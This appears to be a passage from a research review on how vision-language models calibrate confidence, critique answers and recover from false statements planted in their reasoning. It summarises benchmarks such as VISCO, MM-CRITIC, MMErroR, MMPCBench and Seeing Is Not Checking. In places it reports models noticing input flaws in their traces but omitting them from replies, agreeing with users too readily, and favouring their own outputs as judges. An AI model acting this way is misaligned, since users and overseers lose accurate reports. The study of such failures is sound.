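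TGS-pair has a different problem, which is that its average tests the two models somewhat differently. In two of its three parts, the flawed version contains an error in the description or the reasoning but still ends in the correct answer. The base model's single score is supposed to be its confidence in that answer, so a model that judged answers perfectly would give both versions full confidence and get zero on those two parts. VL-Calibration has separate scores for seeing and reasoning, which should fall when the corresponding text contains an error.

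The criticism holds up on the pairs with a wrong answer, which are a fairer test. TGS-pair is an average of three scores, so unless one of the other two is negative, the answer score can be at most about 0.25 for the 8-billion-parameter base model and 0.20 for VL-Calibration. So when a trace argues for 4 and the answer given is 5, stated confidence drops by at most a quarter of the scale, which is a weak response to an obvious contradiction. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) found something similar in five open text-only models, which were nearly as confident in plausible wrong answers as in correct ones when the researchers supplied both.

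The evidence comes from small models built on Qwen language models. These include InternVL3.5 8B, which Yang and colleagues also tested and which had a TGS-self of 0.046 and a TGS-pair of 0.069. The questions are mostly mathematics problems with checkable answers.

The starting point for the 8-billion-parameter model is also uncertain. Its ECE is 0.402 and its AUROC is 0.561 in the main comparison, but they are 0.275 and 0.664 in the comparison with InternVL. Yang and colleagues copied the first pair from Xiao and colleagues' evaluation and probably got the second from their own runs. Starting from 0.664, the gain in AUROC would be 0.10 instead of 0.21, which is still useful.

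### Judging the question instead of the answer

Yang and colleagues suggest that a model could achieve a low ECE by learning how often it succeeds at each level of difficulty. The same strategy also gives a good AUROC. Suppose a model answers 50 easy questions with 90% accuracy and 50 hard ones with 30% accuracy. It states 0.9 for every easy question and 0.3 for every hard one, regardless of its answers. Its ECE is 0. Of the 2,400 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right answer has the higher stated confidence in 1,575, the two are tied in 750, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 75, so the AUROC is 0.81.

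That is higher than VL-Calibration's 0.77, and it would be useful in practice, because sending all the low-confidence answers to a person would catch 35 of the 40 errors. But such a model can't find the five errors among the easy questions, or choose between two different answers to the same question. A model with a low grounding score can therefore still be useful for detecting errors, but only in this limited way.

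Text-only models carry information about difficulty before they answer. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on the activations of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, taken after the model had read the question but before it wrote anything. The classifiers predicted whether the answer would be right, and were more accurate than the models' own stated predictions. Long reasoning seems to make correctness harder to predict this way. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a linear classifier for GPT-OSS-20B, set to reason at length, had an AUROC of 0.64, and a nonlinear one had 0.76.

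However, difficulty is a less reliable guide on unfamiliar material. In *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026) trained similar classifiers for Gemma 3 4B on one collection of medical questions. On other medical collections, the AUROC fell from 0.624 to 0.558, which is close to chance. For questions about given passages of text, it fell from 0.759 to 0.709.

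VL-Calibration shows a similar weakness on questions unlike its training data. Training barely changed the 8-billion-parameter model's AUROC, which went from 0.610 to 0.600 on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, and from 0.629 to 0.627 on MM-Vet, a mixed set of visual tasks. TGS-pair on GQA fell from 0.145 to 0.011. These results fit the idea that training mostly taught the model to recognize hard mathematics problems, but they could have other explanations.

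*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) found that text-only models detected their errors better when trained to state confidence after answering rather than before reasoning. On mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.681 when it stated confidence before reasoning and 0.753 to 0.793 in versions that stated it after answering. With 30 billion parameters, the figures were 0.508 and 0.787 to 0.811. The 0.508 may exaggerate the difference, because confidence stated before reasoning can collapse to a few values during training. Even so, the smaller model got most of its error detection from the question alone, while the larger one got nearly all of it from the reasoning and answer that followed.

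Their own method trains both numbers. The target for the number before reasoning is the model's success rate on the question, and the target for the number after the answer is whether that answer is correct. On three unfamiliar sets of questions, the 7-billion-parameter model's confidence moved slightly in the right direction between the two, rising by an average of 5 percentage points when the answer was right and falling by 4 when it was wrong.

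### When the trace does matter

Longer reasoning can make the stated confidence depend more on the trace. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) edited the traces of R1-Distill-Qwen, a 32-billion-parameter text-only model, and had it state its confidence again. On TriviaQA, which contains factual questions, the original traces gave an ECE of 0.042 and an AUROC of 0.782. When they removed the passages where the model considered alternatives or backtracked, the ECE rose to 0.161 and the AUROC fell to 0.734. Accuracy stayed at about 73%, so the worse scores came from changes in the stated confidence.

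When Yoon and colleagues removed only expressions of doubt such as "maybe", the ECE also got worse (0.109), but the AUROC improved to 0.837. The model became more overconfident but still separated its right answers from its wrong ones, mostly by stating either 95% or 65%. The expressions of doubt seem to have affected the model's level of confidence more than how it ranked its answers by confidence, which is another reason not to judge error detection by how a model reacts to "wait".

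Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, gave the reasoning trace of a similar model, DeepSeek R1-32B, to a separate model that saw nothing else, and it reconstructed very similar confidences. They suggest that stated confidence may simply summarize the alternatives that came up during reasoning. This is nearly the opposite of what Yang and colleagues found.

Images may account for some of the disagreement. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) argues that a VLM's reasoning can reach a confident conclusion even when the visual evidence is unclear. A trace containing "the bar reaches 12" doesn't show how blurred the bar was, so a model that relied on the trace alone would have no basis for lowering its confidence. In Yang and colleagues' tests, errors in the description had the least effect on confidence. The two kinds of test also differ in model size and trace length, and nobody has yet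 run both on the same large VLM.

### Is stated confidence a kind of testimony?

*Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) argues that calibration is an acceptable standard for signals that resemble measurements, such as token probabilities, but not for stated confidence. On this view, "I'm 95% sure" is testimony, like a witness's report, and how far to trust it depends on what the witness saw and what reasons the witness can give.

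The paper proposes three standards for such testimony. Confidence should respond to defeaters (information that undermines a belief, such as learning that the light was poor). It should also be linked to the reasons given for it, and what the model says should cohere with what the image shows. Yang and colleagues' experiments can be read as tests of the link between confidence and reasons.

As an illustration, the paper describes a test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 30 image-classification items. The images were noisy or partly hidden, or the model faced a verbal challenge or pressure without an argument. The model gave specific visual reasons for its answers, but its stated confidence stayed near the maximum under mild degradation. One model and 30 items are too few to support a general conclusion. Near-maximum confidence on a slightly noisy image is also a fault only to the extent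 that the model makes more mistakes on such images, which has to be established by checking its answers.

Scoring testimony by outcomes seems legitimate, despite the claim that it is a category error. A weather forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain is also making a statement to an audience, and Glenn Brier devised his score in 1950 to compare such forecasts with outcomes. Courts and employers also care about a witness's track record. Reasons are a poor substitute for a track record, because language models easily write persuasive reasons for wrong answers, as they did in detailed diagnoses of X-rays that had not been provided.

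The testimony view is stronger where no track record exists, as with a new kind of image or a single high-stakes case. A confidence that reflects only the usual difficulty of a question helps little there, and it matters whether the model detected that this particular scan is blurred. But researchers can also test this against outcomes, by sampling several answers to the same question about the same image and checking whether the right ones get higher confidence than the wrong ones. Difficulty is constant here, so a model whose confidence reflects only the question's difficulty would have an AUROC of 0.5.

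## Benchmarks of critique and correction

Besides stating how confident it is, a model can critique an answer and try to correct it. Researchers test this by giving a model an image, a question and an answer to critique. They can score its verdicts on the whole answer and on each reasoning step, its explanation of any fault, and its corrected answer.

### Why accuracy is a poor score for a critic

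The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right. A critic that approves every answer has an accuracy of 80% but finds no errors. A second critic rejects 15 of the 20 wrong answers and 20 of the 80 right ones. Its accuracy is lower, at 75%, even though it catches three-quarters of the errors.

The F1 score gives no credit for approving right answers. It depends only on the errors a critic finds, the errors it misses and its false alarms:

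$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{found}}{2 \times \text{found} + \text{missed} + \text{false alarms}}$$

The critic that approves everything has an F1 score of 0, and the second critic scores 30/55, or 0.55. But a critic that rejects everything would score 0.33 here, and more on a set with more wrong answers, so an F1 score means little without that baseline.

A critic can reject a wrong answer for a bad reason, and a benchmark can detect this only by scoring the explanation. Scores for correction need to count both the wrong answers a model fixes and the right answers it makes wrong, because a model that changes many answers may do both.

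### Following a critique and writing one

*VISCO* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, December 2024) was the first benchmark to score critiques of visual reasoning step by step. Its questions come from 18 existing datasets and cover eight tasks, including mathematics, science, counting and reading text in images. GPT-4o and six open models answered them in at most five reasoning steps. Three trained annotators marked each of the 5,604 steps as right or wrong and explained every error. Of the 1,645 answers, 502 were wrong, and another 179 were right but contained a faulty step.

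Wu and colleagues calculate F1 separately for answers, steps and explanations, on a scale from 0 to 100. For explanations, an error counts as found only if the critic's reason matches the annotators' reason, as judged by GPT-4o. The overall score is the geometric mean of the three:

$$\text{VISCore} = (F_{1,\text{answer}} \times F_{1,\text{step}} \times F_{1,\text{explanation}})^{1/3}$$

A geometric mean stays low if any of its parts is low, so a critic gains little from guessing verdicts that it can't explain.

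In the correction task, a model receives an answer with a critique and writes a new answer. The correction gain is the percentage of wrong answers it corrects minus the percentage of right answers it makes wrong. Wu and colleagues measured this gain with the model's own critiques and with the annotators' critiques. The table shows seven of the 24 models.

| Model | F1, answers | F1, steps | F1, explanations | VISCore | Gain, own critique | Gain, human critique |
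|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.0 | 57.2 | 39.8 | 52.4 | 28.8 | 76.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.8 | 58.1 | 37.6 | 51.3 | 25.6 | 73.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55.6 | 51.2 | 32.0 | 45.0 | 24.9 | 78.0 |
| LLaVA-Critic 72B | 53.9 | 50.9 | 28.2 | 42.6 | 15.4 | 58.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 72B | 47.1 | 42.0 | 22.2 | 35.3 | −10.2 | 33.4 |
| InternVL2 76B | 37.7 | 28.6 | 17.0 | 26.4 | 11.7 | 72.7 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 44.6 | 33.6 | 6.9 | 21.8 | −8.7 | 40.3 |

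The three closed models had gains of 74 to 78 points with human critiques but only 25 to 29 with their own. Nine open models had negative gains with their own critiques, meaning they changed right answers to wrong ones at a higher rate than they corrected wrong ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that writing the critique is the bottleneck.

That conclusion seems right, but the human critiques make correction look easier than it is. Some questions have only two possible answers, such as whether there is a knife in the picture, so a critique that marks "yes" as wrong reveals the correct answer. The critiques also mark right answers as right, which shows the model which ones to keep. The high gains are therefore better evidence that models can follow a good critique than that they can solve a problem on a second attempt.

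Critique and correction are also partly separate skills. InternVL2 76B was a worse critic than LLaVA-OneVision 72B but had a much better correction gain. LLaVA-Critic, which is LLaVA-OneVision with extra training in judging answers, improved on both. (The section on when to check again or decline covers training models to revise.)

A model can have a positive correction gain and still lose accuracy, because the benchmark has more than twice as many right answers as wrong ones. For example, a model that corrects 20% of the wrong answers and spoils 12% of the right ones has a gain of 8 points, but its accuracy falls because it corrects about 100 answers and spoils about 137. Small gains such as InternVL2 76B's 11.7 are therefore weak evidence that a round of critique is worth running.

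Wu and colleagues also report that useful critique mostly appears in models with about 70 billion parameters or more. They compare the models with random guessing, which has an F1 of 37.9 for answers. Rejecting every answer would score 46.8, and only three of the six large open models without critique training do better, the best scoring 49.4. GPT-4o is clearly above both baselines but well below the human score of 86.5 on the combined measure, although the annotator who set that score had the correct answers.

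### Three common faults

Critics did worse on perception tasks than on reasoning tasks. GPT-4o's VISCore was 46.8 on perception and 55.7 on reasoning, while the annotator did slightly better on perception. Even on reasoning tasks, a manual review of 100 faulty critiques found that misreading the image was the only cause of 38% of the critics' errors and contributed to another 22%. For example, one critic approved a step that used values misread from the image.

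The second fault is that every model rejected too few answers. LLaVA-1.6 34B rejected only 5.7%. GPT-4o rejected 24.1%, although 30.5% were wrong. Together with its F1 of 63.0, these figures imply that GPT-4o caught roughly 56% of the wrong answers and that about 29% of the answers it rejected were correct. Wu and colleagues suggest that ordinary training encourages models to agree with users.

Critics also assumed too readily that an error spreads to later steps, although the prompt told them to judge each step in isolation. In one example, the critic rejected both step 4, which contained an error, and step 5, which depended only on step 3. Wu and colleagues confirmed the pattern by having a language model insert an error into the middle of correct reasoning. The critics then rejected many more of the unchanged steps, especially those after the error. A critic with this fault can judge the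 whole answer reasonably but give bad advice about what to repair.

### Checking each claim against the image

Wu and colleagues designed the LookBack method to address the first two faults. The model turns each factual claim in the reasoning into a question. For example, "the toilet is directly behind the cat" would become "Is the toilet directly behind the cat?" The model answers these questions and the original question from the image before it writes the critique.

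| Model | VISCore, before / after | Correction gain, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 8B | 23.3 / 30.7 | 5.5 / 11.7 |
| InternVL2 26B | 25.2 / 38.7 | 6.0 / 14.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.0 / 55.5 | 24.9 / 36.4 |
| GPT-4o | 52.2 / 57.7 | 28.8 / 34.9 |

The largest improvements were 13.5 points in critique and 11.5 in correction. The four models also rejected more answers than before, and their rejection rates of 31% to 34% were slightly higher than the share of answers that were wrong.

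It is less clear which part of LookBack helps. Two of the models improved much more on perception than on reasoning tasks, as one would expect from re-checking visual claims, but Gemini 1.5 Pro improved more on reasoning. The method also makes the model solve the original question again, so some of the benefit may come from comparing two answers. It requires several extra calls per answer, and its generated questions can omit context. For example, when the reasoning mentioned a blue car in the first of four images, the question referred only to "the blue car".

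### Newer models and planted errors

*MMErroR* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models newer than those in VISCO on 1,997 pieces of reasoning, each with a single error that GPT-5 had inserted and human experts had checked. The models had to classify the cause of each error as a misreading of the image, faulty reasoning, a misunderstood question or wrong background knowledge.

When the prompt said there was an error, Gemini 3 Pro Preview named the right type in 66.7% of cases, the best result of any model. Human experts, who also knew there was an error, scored between 76% and 90%. When "no error" was added as an option, Gemini's score fell to 61.4% and Llama 4 Maverick's fell from 39.5% to 18.1%, so a tendency not to point out errors still seems to be a serious problem in some models.

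The benchmark contains no correct reasoning, so it can't measure false alarms or penalize a critic that always objects. This makes the test easier than real use. The error types also depend partly on how they are defined, so a critic could spot a misread number but choose the wrong category for it.

Shi and colleagues also used 200 of the questions to measure how much different hints help with correction. Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered 81.0% correctly on its own and 82.5% when it saw the faulty reasoning. Pointing out the faulty step raised this to 84.0%, and naming the type of error raised it to 90.5%. This agrees with VISCO's finding that models make good use of a diagnosis from someone else.

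### Verdicts, corrections and choices in MM-CRITIC

*MM-CRITIC* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of tasks, with 4,471 answers to questions from more than 500 tasks. The tasks fall into eight types, including perception, planning, mathematics and coding. Twelve open models with at most 26 billion parameters wrote the answers.

GPT-4o annotated the data instead of humans. Its prompt included the correct or reference answer, and it marked each answer as right or wrong, rated the answer's quality from 0 to 10 and wrote a reference critique. GPT-4.1 then scored each critic's text against the reference critique, whose own score was set at 8.

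In the basic test, the critic gives a verdict on an answer and critiques it. In the correction test, it writes a better version of a poor or mediocre answer. In the comparison test, it picks the better of two answers, where chance accuracy is 50%.

| Model | Verdict accuracy | Critique score | Correction score | Poor or medium | Medium or good | Poor or good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 90.0% | 7.9 | 6.2 | 84% | 66% | 83% |
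| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.5% | 8.5 | 7.8 | 86% | 72% | 94% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.1% | 8.1 | 7.0 | 84% | 58% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 83.0% | 7.5 | 6.0 | 85% | 59% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 83.4% | 6.9 | 5.5 | 73% | 51% | 70% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.8% | 5.9 | 3.0 | 85% | 66% | 82% |

The verdict accuracies are hard to interpret without knowing what share of the answers were right. For example, o4-mini's accuracy was 97% on planning tasks in the main part of the benchmark, but a critic that rejected every plan might have done nearly as well. Good planning answers seem to have been scarce, since the comparison test has only one planning pair that matches a medium answer with a good one.

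The critique scores depend partly on length. Qwen2.5-VL 32B scored 8.2 and the 72B version 6.9, although their verdict accuracies were almost the same (82.9% and 83.4%). Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model's longer critiques, which GPT-4.1 tended to prefer. They repeated the scoring for five models with reference critiques from Gemini 2.5 Flash and with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. The ranking hardly changed, which is evidence against favoritism towards OpenAI's models, but the judges may share a preference for length.

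Correction scores were lower than critique scores for all nine models that took both tests. But in the correction test, models are told that the original answer is not good enough and are asked for their own. A model can do well by ignoring the original and solving the problem from scratch, so the test doesn't require error detection.

Critique scores were highest for good answers, lower for bad ones, and lowest for answers of medium quality. Zeng and colleagues reason that clearly good and clearly bad answers are easier to recognize. This is plausible, but a critique of a right answer has to do little more than approve it, so a model that rarely objects could also score well there. The gap between bad and medium-quality answers is the more useful finding, because medium-quality answers are also the most likely to mislead a user.

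The comparison test partly supports this. Choosing between a medium and a good answer was the hardest task for every model, though the test included only 76 such pairs. But most models were no better at telling poor answers from good ones than poor from medium ones, and GPT-4o was 11 percentage points worse. A larger difference in quality should make the choice easier, so GPT-4o's quality ratings may be unreliable, or the sets of pairs may differ in other ways.

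### When the fault is in the question

These tests explicitly ask the model to judge, but users rarely do, and the fault may be in their own question. *MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 3,146 flawed inputs without hinting that anything was wrong. Some questions contradicted the image, some were ambiguous, and some lacked an image or a necessary part of it. A model got credit for detection only if its reply explicitly pointed out the problem, so silently working around it counted as a miss.

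The models detected 33% of the flaws on average. Qwen3-VL 235B, an open model, detected the most, at 60.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best closed model, at 40.2%. Li and colleagues also tested seven of the models on 639 valid inputs, each paired with a flawed version. On these pairs, Qwen3-VL detected 58.8% of the flaws but also flagged 18.8% of the valid inputs as flawed, while Claude detected 39.6% of the flaws and flagged 1.6% of the valid inputs.

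The better choice between the two depends on how common flawed questions are. If 100 of 1,000 questions are flawed, then at these rates Qwen3-VL would catch 59 of them and raise 169 false alarms, while Claude would catch 40 and raise 14. Most users would probably prefer Claude, even though it ranks lower.

Detection rates varied greatly with the type of flaw, averaging 71% for questions that no evidence could answer, such as predictions of the future, but only 12% when two images contradicted each other. When the image was missing, the average was 46%, and Gemini 3 Pro mentioned the problem in only 29% of cases, in line with the mirages that Asadi and colleagues found. Models failed to mention damage to the important parts of an image about 81% of the time, whether the damage was light or severe.

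Some of the missed flaws appeared in the models' reasoning traces. For five models with readable traces, an average of 47% of the flaws were identified in the trace, but only 28% in the final reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 left out 28% of the flaws identified in its traces, and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision left out 68%. In these cases the models detected the flaws but didn't report them, so a system that reads the traces could recover many of the warnings.

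### Judging one's own answers

None of these benchmarks mainly tests self-critique. In VISCO, all critics judge the same answers from seven models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote none of those answers, and GPT-4o wrote only some. In VISCO's correction test, a model's "own critique" is therefore one it wrote itself, usually about another model's answer. In MM-CRITIC, only three of the critics, all small models, also wrote some of the answers. GPT-5 wrote the faulty reasoning in MMErroR but was not a critic. MMPCBench tests criticism of a user's input.

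Models are biased toward their own work when they judge it. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 VLMs caption the same 4,500 images, then score their own and one another's captions. All 12 favored their own captions, even after the scores were adjusted for how generous each judge was and how highly the judges as a group rated each model's captions. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an unusually high score to one of its own captions that included an invented detail.

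*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) isolates the effect of authorship more directly, in a text-only experiment that placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. Across 14 open models without long reasoning, the success rate was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was in the model's own reply. The effect was smaller for errors that models had really made. Models caught only 4% to 11% of these when Tsui presented them as the user's, so most went unnoticed whoever seemed to have made them. The next section covers planted errors in a VLM's own reasoning.

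Another reason to expect self-critique to be harder than critiquing another model's answer is that a model may repeat its own misreading of an image when it checks its answer, just as repeated samples can. When it critiques another model's answer, it compares that answer with a separate reading of the image. Scores on other models' answers therefore probably overstate how well a model can find its own mistakes.

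Self-checking can still help if the check differs enough from the original task. In *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model that had mentioned a nonexistent clock in a caption correctly answered "no" when asked "Is there a clock in the image?" Removing invented objects that the model rejected this way cut the share of captions with such objects from 49.0% to 36.0%. This applies LookBack's idea to a model's own output. But the measure counts only invented objects, so it doesn't show how many real objects the model would also have rejected.

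## Will a model correct a false statement in its own reasoning?

If a model misreads a color or a number early in its reasoning, every later step can follow logically and still be wrong. The image remains available, so the model could look again and correct itself. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (Lyu, Shi and Wang, 2026) tests whether models do this by inserting one false sentence into the reasoning of ten models.

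In one example, the open model Kimi-VL-A3B correctly identifies a cap in a photograph as black. The researchers then start the model's reasoning trace with the false statement that the cap is red and let the model continue. It answers "red", although the image hasn't changed. When they keep the false statement but replace the image with a written description, the model answers "black" again.

This technique requires control over the text the model continues from. Most closed models don't allow that, so nearly all the evidence comes from open ones.

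### Which answers count

The benchmark has 3,000 questions, with 1,000 each on everyday scenes, charts, and mathematics problems shown as images of a printed page. Each false sentence leads to a particular wrong answer. For example, one problem asks for $x$ in $2^8 = 4^x$, and the correct answer is 4. The false sentence gives the exponent on the left as 10, which would make the answer 5. The researchers call it a recovery when the model answers correctly after a false sentence, and an adoption when it gives the answer that the sentence implies.

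A model might answer wrongly after a false sentence is inserted for reasons other than failing to check it. The model might be unable to read the image, or any inserted sentence might disrupt its reasoning. Lyu and colleagues therefore also tried a true sentence and a neutral one ("Let me carefully examine the image to answer the question"). They counted only questions that the model answered correctly both with nothing inserted and with the true sentence, which left 555 to 979 questions per model in each domain.

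After the neutral sentence, the models averaged 94% accuracy on these questions for scenes, 96% for charts and 94% for mathematics. They answered each question only once per condition, so a rerun would probably have lost a few right answers too, and the neutral sentence may do no harm on scenes. On mathematics, some models lost more accuracy after the neutral sentence. GLM-4.1V-9B, for example, scored only 79%, so its 76% after a false sentence is weak evidence about the effect of the falsehood.

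### Recovery rates for ten models

The table shows how often each model still gave the right answer after a false sentence in its reasoning. The column for scenes as text includes only questions the model could solve in both forms.

| Model | Scenes | Scenes as text | Charts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 84% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 65% | 96% | 81% | 92% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 59% | 52% | 78% | 82% |
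| GLM-4.1V-9B | 58% | 92% | 78% | 76% |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 57% | 97% | 88% | 69% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 54% | 83% | 74% | 93% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 46% | 93% | 57% | 68% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39% | 95% | 57% | 84% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 20% | 88% | 41% | 62% |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL | 16% | 61% | 39% | 51% |
| Average | 50% | 86% | 69% | 78% |

Most of the failures on scenes were adoptions, which made up 46% of all answers there. The models did better on charts and mathematics, probably because a wrong value often produces an odd result or conflicts with something printed on the page, whereas a wrong detail in a scene, such as the color of a cap, can be as plausible as the right one.

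Another possible explanation is that a false sentence about a scene practically states the wrong answer, while one about a mathematics problem changes only one of the givens. The chart results count against this, because models recovered more often when the question asked only for the falsified value (74%) than when they had to calculate with it (68%).

### Near-certain answers were no safer

Models were hardly more likely to recover from a false sentence when they were nearly certain of the answer without it. Lyu and colleagues recorded the probability of the final answer, with nothing inserted, for 500 of the scene questions. Where this probability was at least 0.99, the average recovery rate was 47.5%. For all the counted questions among those 500, it works out at about 46%.

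Some models differed from the average. On near-certain questions, MiMo-VL-7B recovered less often than usual and Qwen3.5-9B more often, though these results are based on 87 and 43 questions respectively. The probability is also an imperfect measure of how clearly a model sees. The final answer normally comes after the reasoning, which may already contain it, so a value of 0.99 can partly reflect agreement with the model's own text. But a check that doesn't depend on probabilities gave a similar result, with 56.5% recovery on the 544 scene questions that all ten models could answer unaided.

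Token-probability confidence was measured in runs without the false sentence, so a high value doesn't mean that the model would catch a slip, and it doesn't show whether confidence drops after the model adopts one. Results from text-only models give some reason to doubt that confidence would reveal the error. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) found that stated confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong reasoning and 4.87 for right reasoning. A linear classifier on the models' activations separated the two with an AUROC of 0.95, so the activations carried much more information about errors than the stated confidence did. The researchers could not use this signal to correct the errors.

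### Checking against text is easier

Replacing the image with a description raised average recovery on scenes from 50% to 86%. For example, when shown a photograph of a short-haired skateboarder, InternVL3.5-8B accepted a false sentence that his hair was long. When given the description instead, it used the phrase "short-haired" to correct the error.

The descriptions also mention other objects and colors, and their writers had not seen the question. In a sample of 500, 110 descriptions left out the relevant detail, so the researchers added it in a clause. This made the text easier to use, but text still had an advantage of about 31 percentage points on the other 390. The advantage was about 9 points on charts and 9 on mathematics. The exception was Qwen3.6-35B, which did worse with text on both scenes and charts.

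Work on text-only models also suggests that the problem is not just a general inability to recover from bad reasoning. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, inserted wrong steps and invented facts into the reasoning traces of nine models, which still nearly always reached the right answer. Their test was easier in one respect, because even the earliest insertion came about a tenth of the way into a correct trace, so the models had some correct reasoning to fall back on. Earlier insertions did more harm.

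### Phrasing, placement and model size

Adding "Looking at the image" to the start of the false sentence usually made recovery less likely. Qwen3-VL-30B's recovery rate fell from 62% to 43% on 500 scene questions, and Qwen3.6-35B's fell from 85% to 43% on mathematics. The models seem to use the claimed observation in place of making their own.

Presenting the false statement as a condition of the problem lowered recovery on scenes from 48% to 8% for InternVL3.5-8B but raised it from 17% to 54% for Kimi-VL-A3B. Low recovery is harder to criticize here, since accepting a problem's conditions is often right.

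Lyu and colleagues also moved the false sentence from the model's reasoning to the user's prompt. On scenes, this raised recovery from 17% to 63% for Kimi-VL-A3B and from 15% to 62% for ERNIE-4.5-VL, but lowered it from 84% to 37% for Gemma-4-26B. Gemma-4-26B, the best model at correcting its own reasoning, was one of the more easily misled by a user. Tsui's finding that models correct errors more often when they appear in the user's message therefore doesn't hold for every VLM.

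Larger models recovered somewhat more often. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the recovery rate on scenes was 14% with 2 billion parameters, 37% with both 4 and 9 billion, and 50% with 35 billion. The 4-billion-parameter model was already as accurate as the larger ones when no false statement was inserted, so checking kept improving with model size after perception had leveled off.

Shi and colleagues swapped the image after a model had reasoned about it, then inserted a phrase, worded as the model's own, about checking the image again. The 8-billion-parameter reasoning version of Qwen3-VL lost 39 percentage points of accuracy compared with answering about the new image from scratch. The larger 235-billion-parameter version lost 55, falling from 88.8% to 34.1%. When a user's message asked the larger model to look again, its accuracy returned to 85.4%, so it could read the new image despite the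 old reasoning, but the inserted phrase was not enough to make it do so.

### Looking at the object without questioning the sentence

A loss of attention to the image does not seem to explain why models adopt a false statement. Lyu and colleagues measured how much attention went to the image just after the inserted sentence in four models. In 9 of 12 combinations of model and domain, the amount did not clearly differ between traces that recovered and traces that adopted the falsehood. When MiMo-VL-7B adopted a falsehood about a scene, its attention was still 3.9 times as dense on the object in question as on the rest of the image.

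Attention shows where a model takes information from, but not how it uses it. The written traces are more informative. Two language models labeled a sample of 3,000 traces. Among traces that ended in the false answer, one labeler found a mention of the conflict in only 2% and the other in only 7%. Even among traces that recovered, more than half used the correct fact without mentioning the false one, and only 21% to 26% contained an explicit correction.

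A program that searches traces for expressions of doubt would therefore miss most of these errors. Comparing the trace with the final answer would help only occasionally, because just 742 of the 2,914 traces that committed to the false answer still ended in the right one. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in text-only models.

There are signs that the models represent the falsehood internally. For two of them, a linear classifier trained on the activations at the end of the inserted sentence distinguished true sentences from false ones 74% to 83% of the time. But many of the false sentences used the word "blue", so the classifier may have partly learned to detect that word.

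### Three remedies

The first remedy increases attention to the image while the model writes. The second adds "Let me check this condition against the image" after the inserted sentence. The third fine-tunes the model on 750 separate questions, using example traces that begin with a false sentence, check it against the image and reach the right answer. The table compares the remedies on the two models that received all three, with results for the added sentence pooled from the three domains.

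| Remedy | InternVL3.5-8B, after a false / true sentence | MiMo-VL-7B, after a false / true sentence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% / 100% | 70% / 100% |
| Doubled attention to the image | 58% / not reported | 71% / not reported |
| Added sentence about checking | 75% / 91% | 74% / 94% |
| Fine-tuning | 88% / 96% | 85% / 94% |

(The 100% figures follow from the way the researchers selected the questions, so a small drop from them is not necessarily a cost of the remedy.)

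Doubling attention had almost no effect, as one would expect if the models already attended to the right object. A more elaborate version raised MiMo-VL-7B to 75% but lowered InternVL3.5-8B to 59%.

The sentence about checking raised recovery on scenes for all ten models, by an average of 8 percentage points. Results on the other domains were uneven. On charts, ERNIE-4.5-VL gained 30 points and Qwen3.6-35B lost 15. On mathematics, GLM-4.1V-9B lost 14. The sentence also caused mistakes when the inserted statement was true. In that case, Qwen3.6-35B got 80% of its chart questions right after the sentence about checking, compared with 99% after the neutral sentence.

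Lyu and colleagues describe this as over-correction, but at least one case was different. Qwen3.6-35B confirmed a true statement about a chart and then answered "True", responding to the request to check the statement instead of the original question, which asked for the difference between two values.

In text-only models, a much shorter prompt had a larger effect. Tsui found that adding "Wait" after an error removed 89% of the gap between how often models correct a user's errors and how often they correct their own. The prompt may work better in text-only models because the evidence against the error is also text.

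Fine-tuning gave the best results. It raised recovery from 44% to 87% for InternVL3.5-8B and from 55% to 83% for MiMo-VL-7B even when the false sentence began with "Looking at the image", which was not in the training examples. The models still did well after true sentences, so they had not simply learned to reject the first sentence. Accuracy on scenes with nothing inserted also rose, from 68% to 78% for InternVL and from 80% to 82% for MiMo.

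As a control, the researchers trained a second copy of each model on the same questions with true sentences. The MiMo-VL-7B control recovered only 59% of the time, partly because it often ran out of space before answering. The first copy's 26-point lead over the control therefore exaggerates the benefit for that model, and its 15-point gain over the original is a fairer estimate.

### Planted errors and a model's own

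A sentence written by a researcher may affect a model differently from one the model wrote itself. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that language models can recognize their own text and react to it differently. A model might treat an unfamiliar opening as an instruction.

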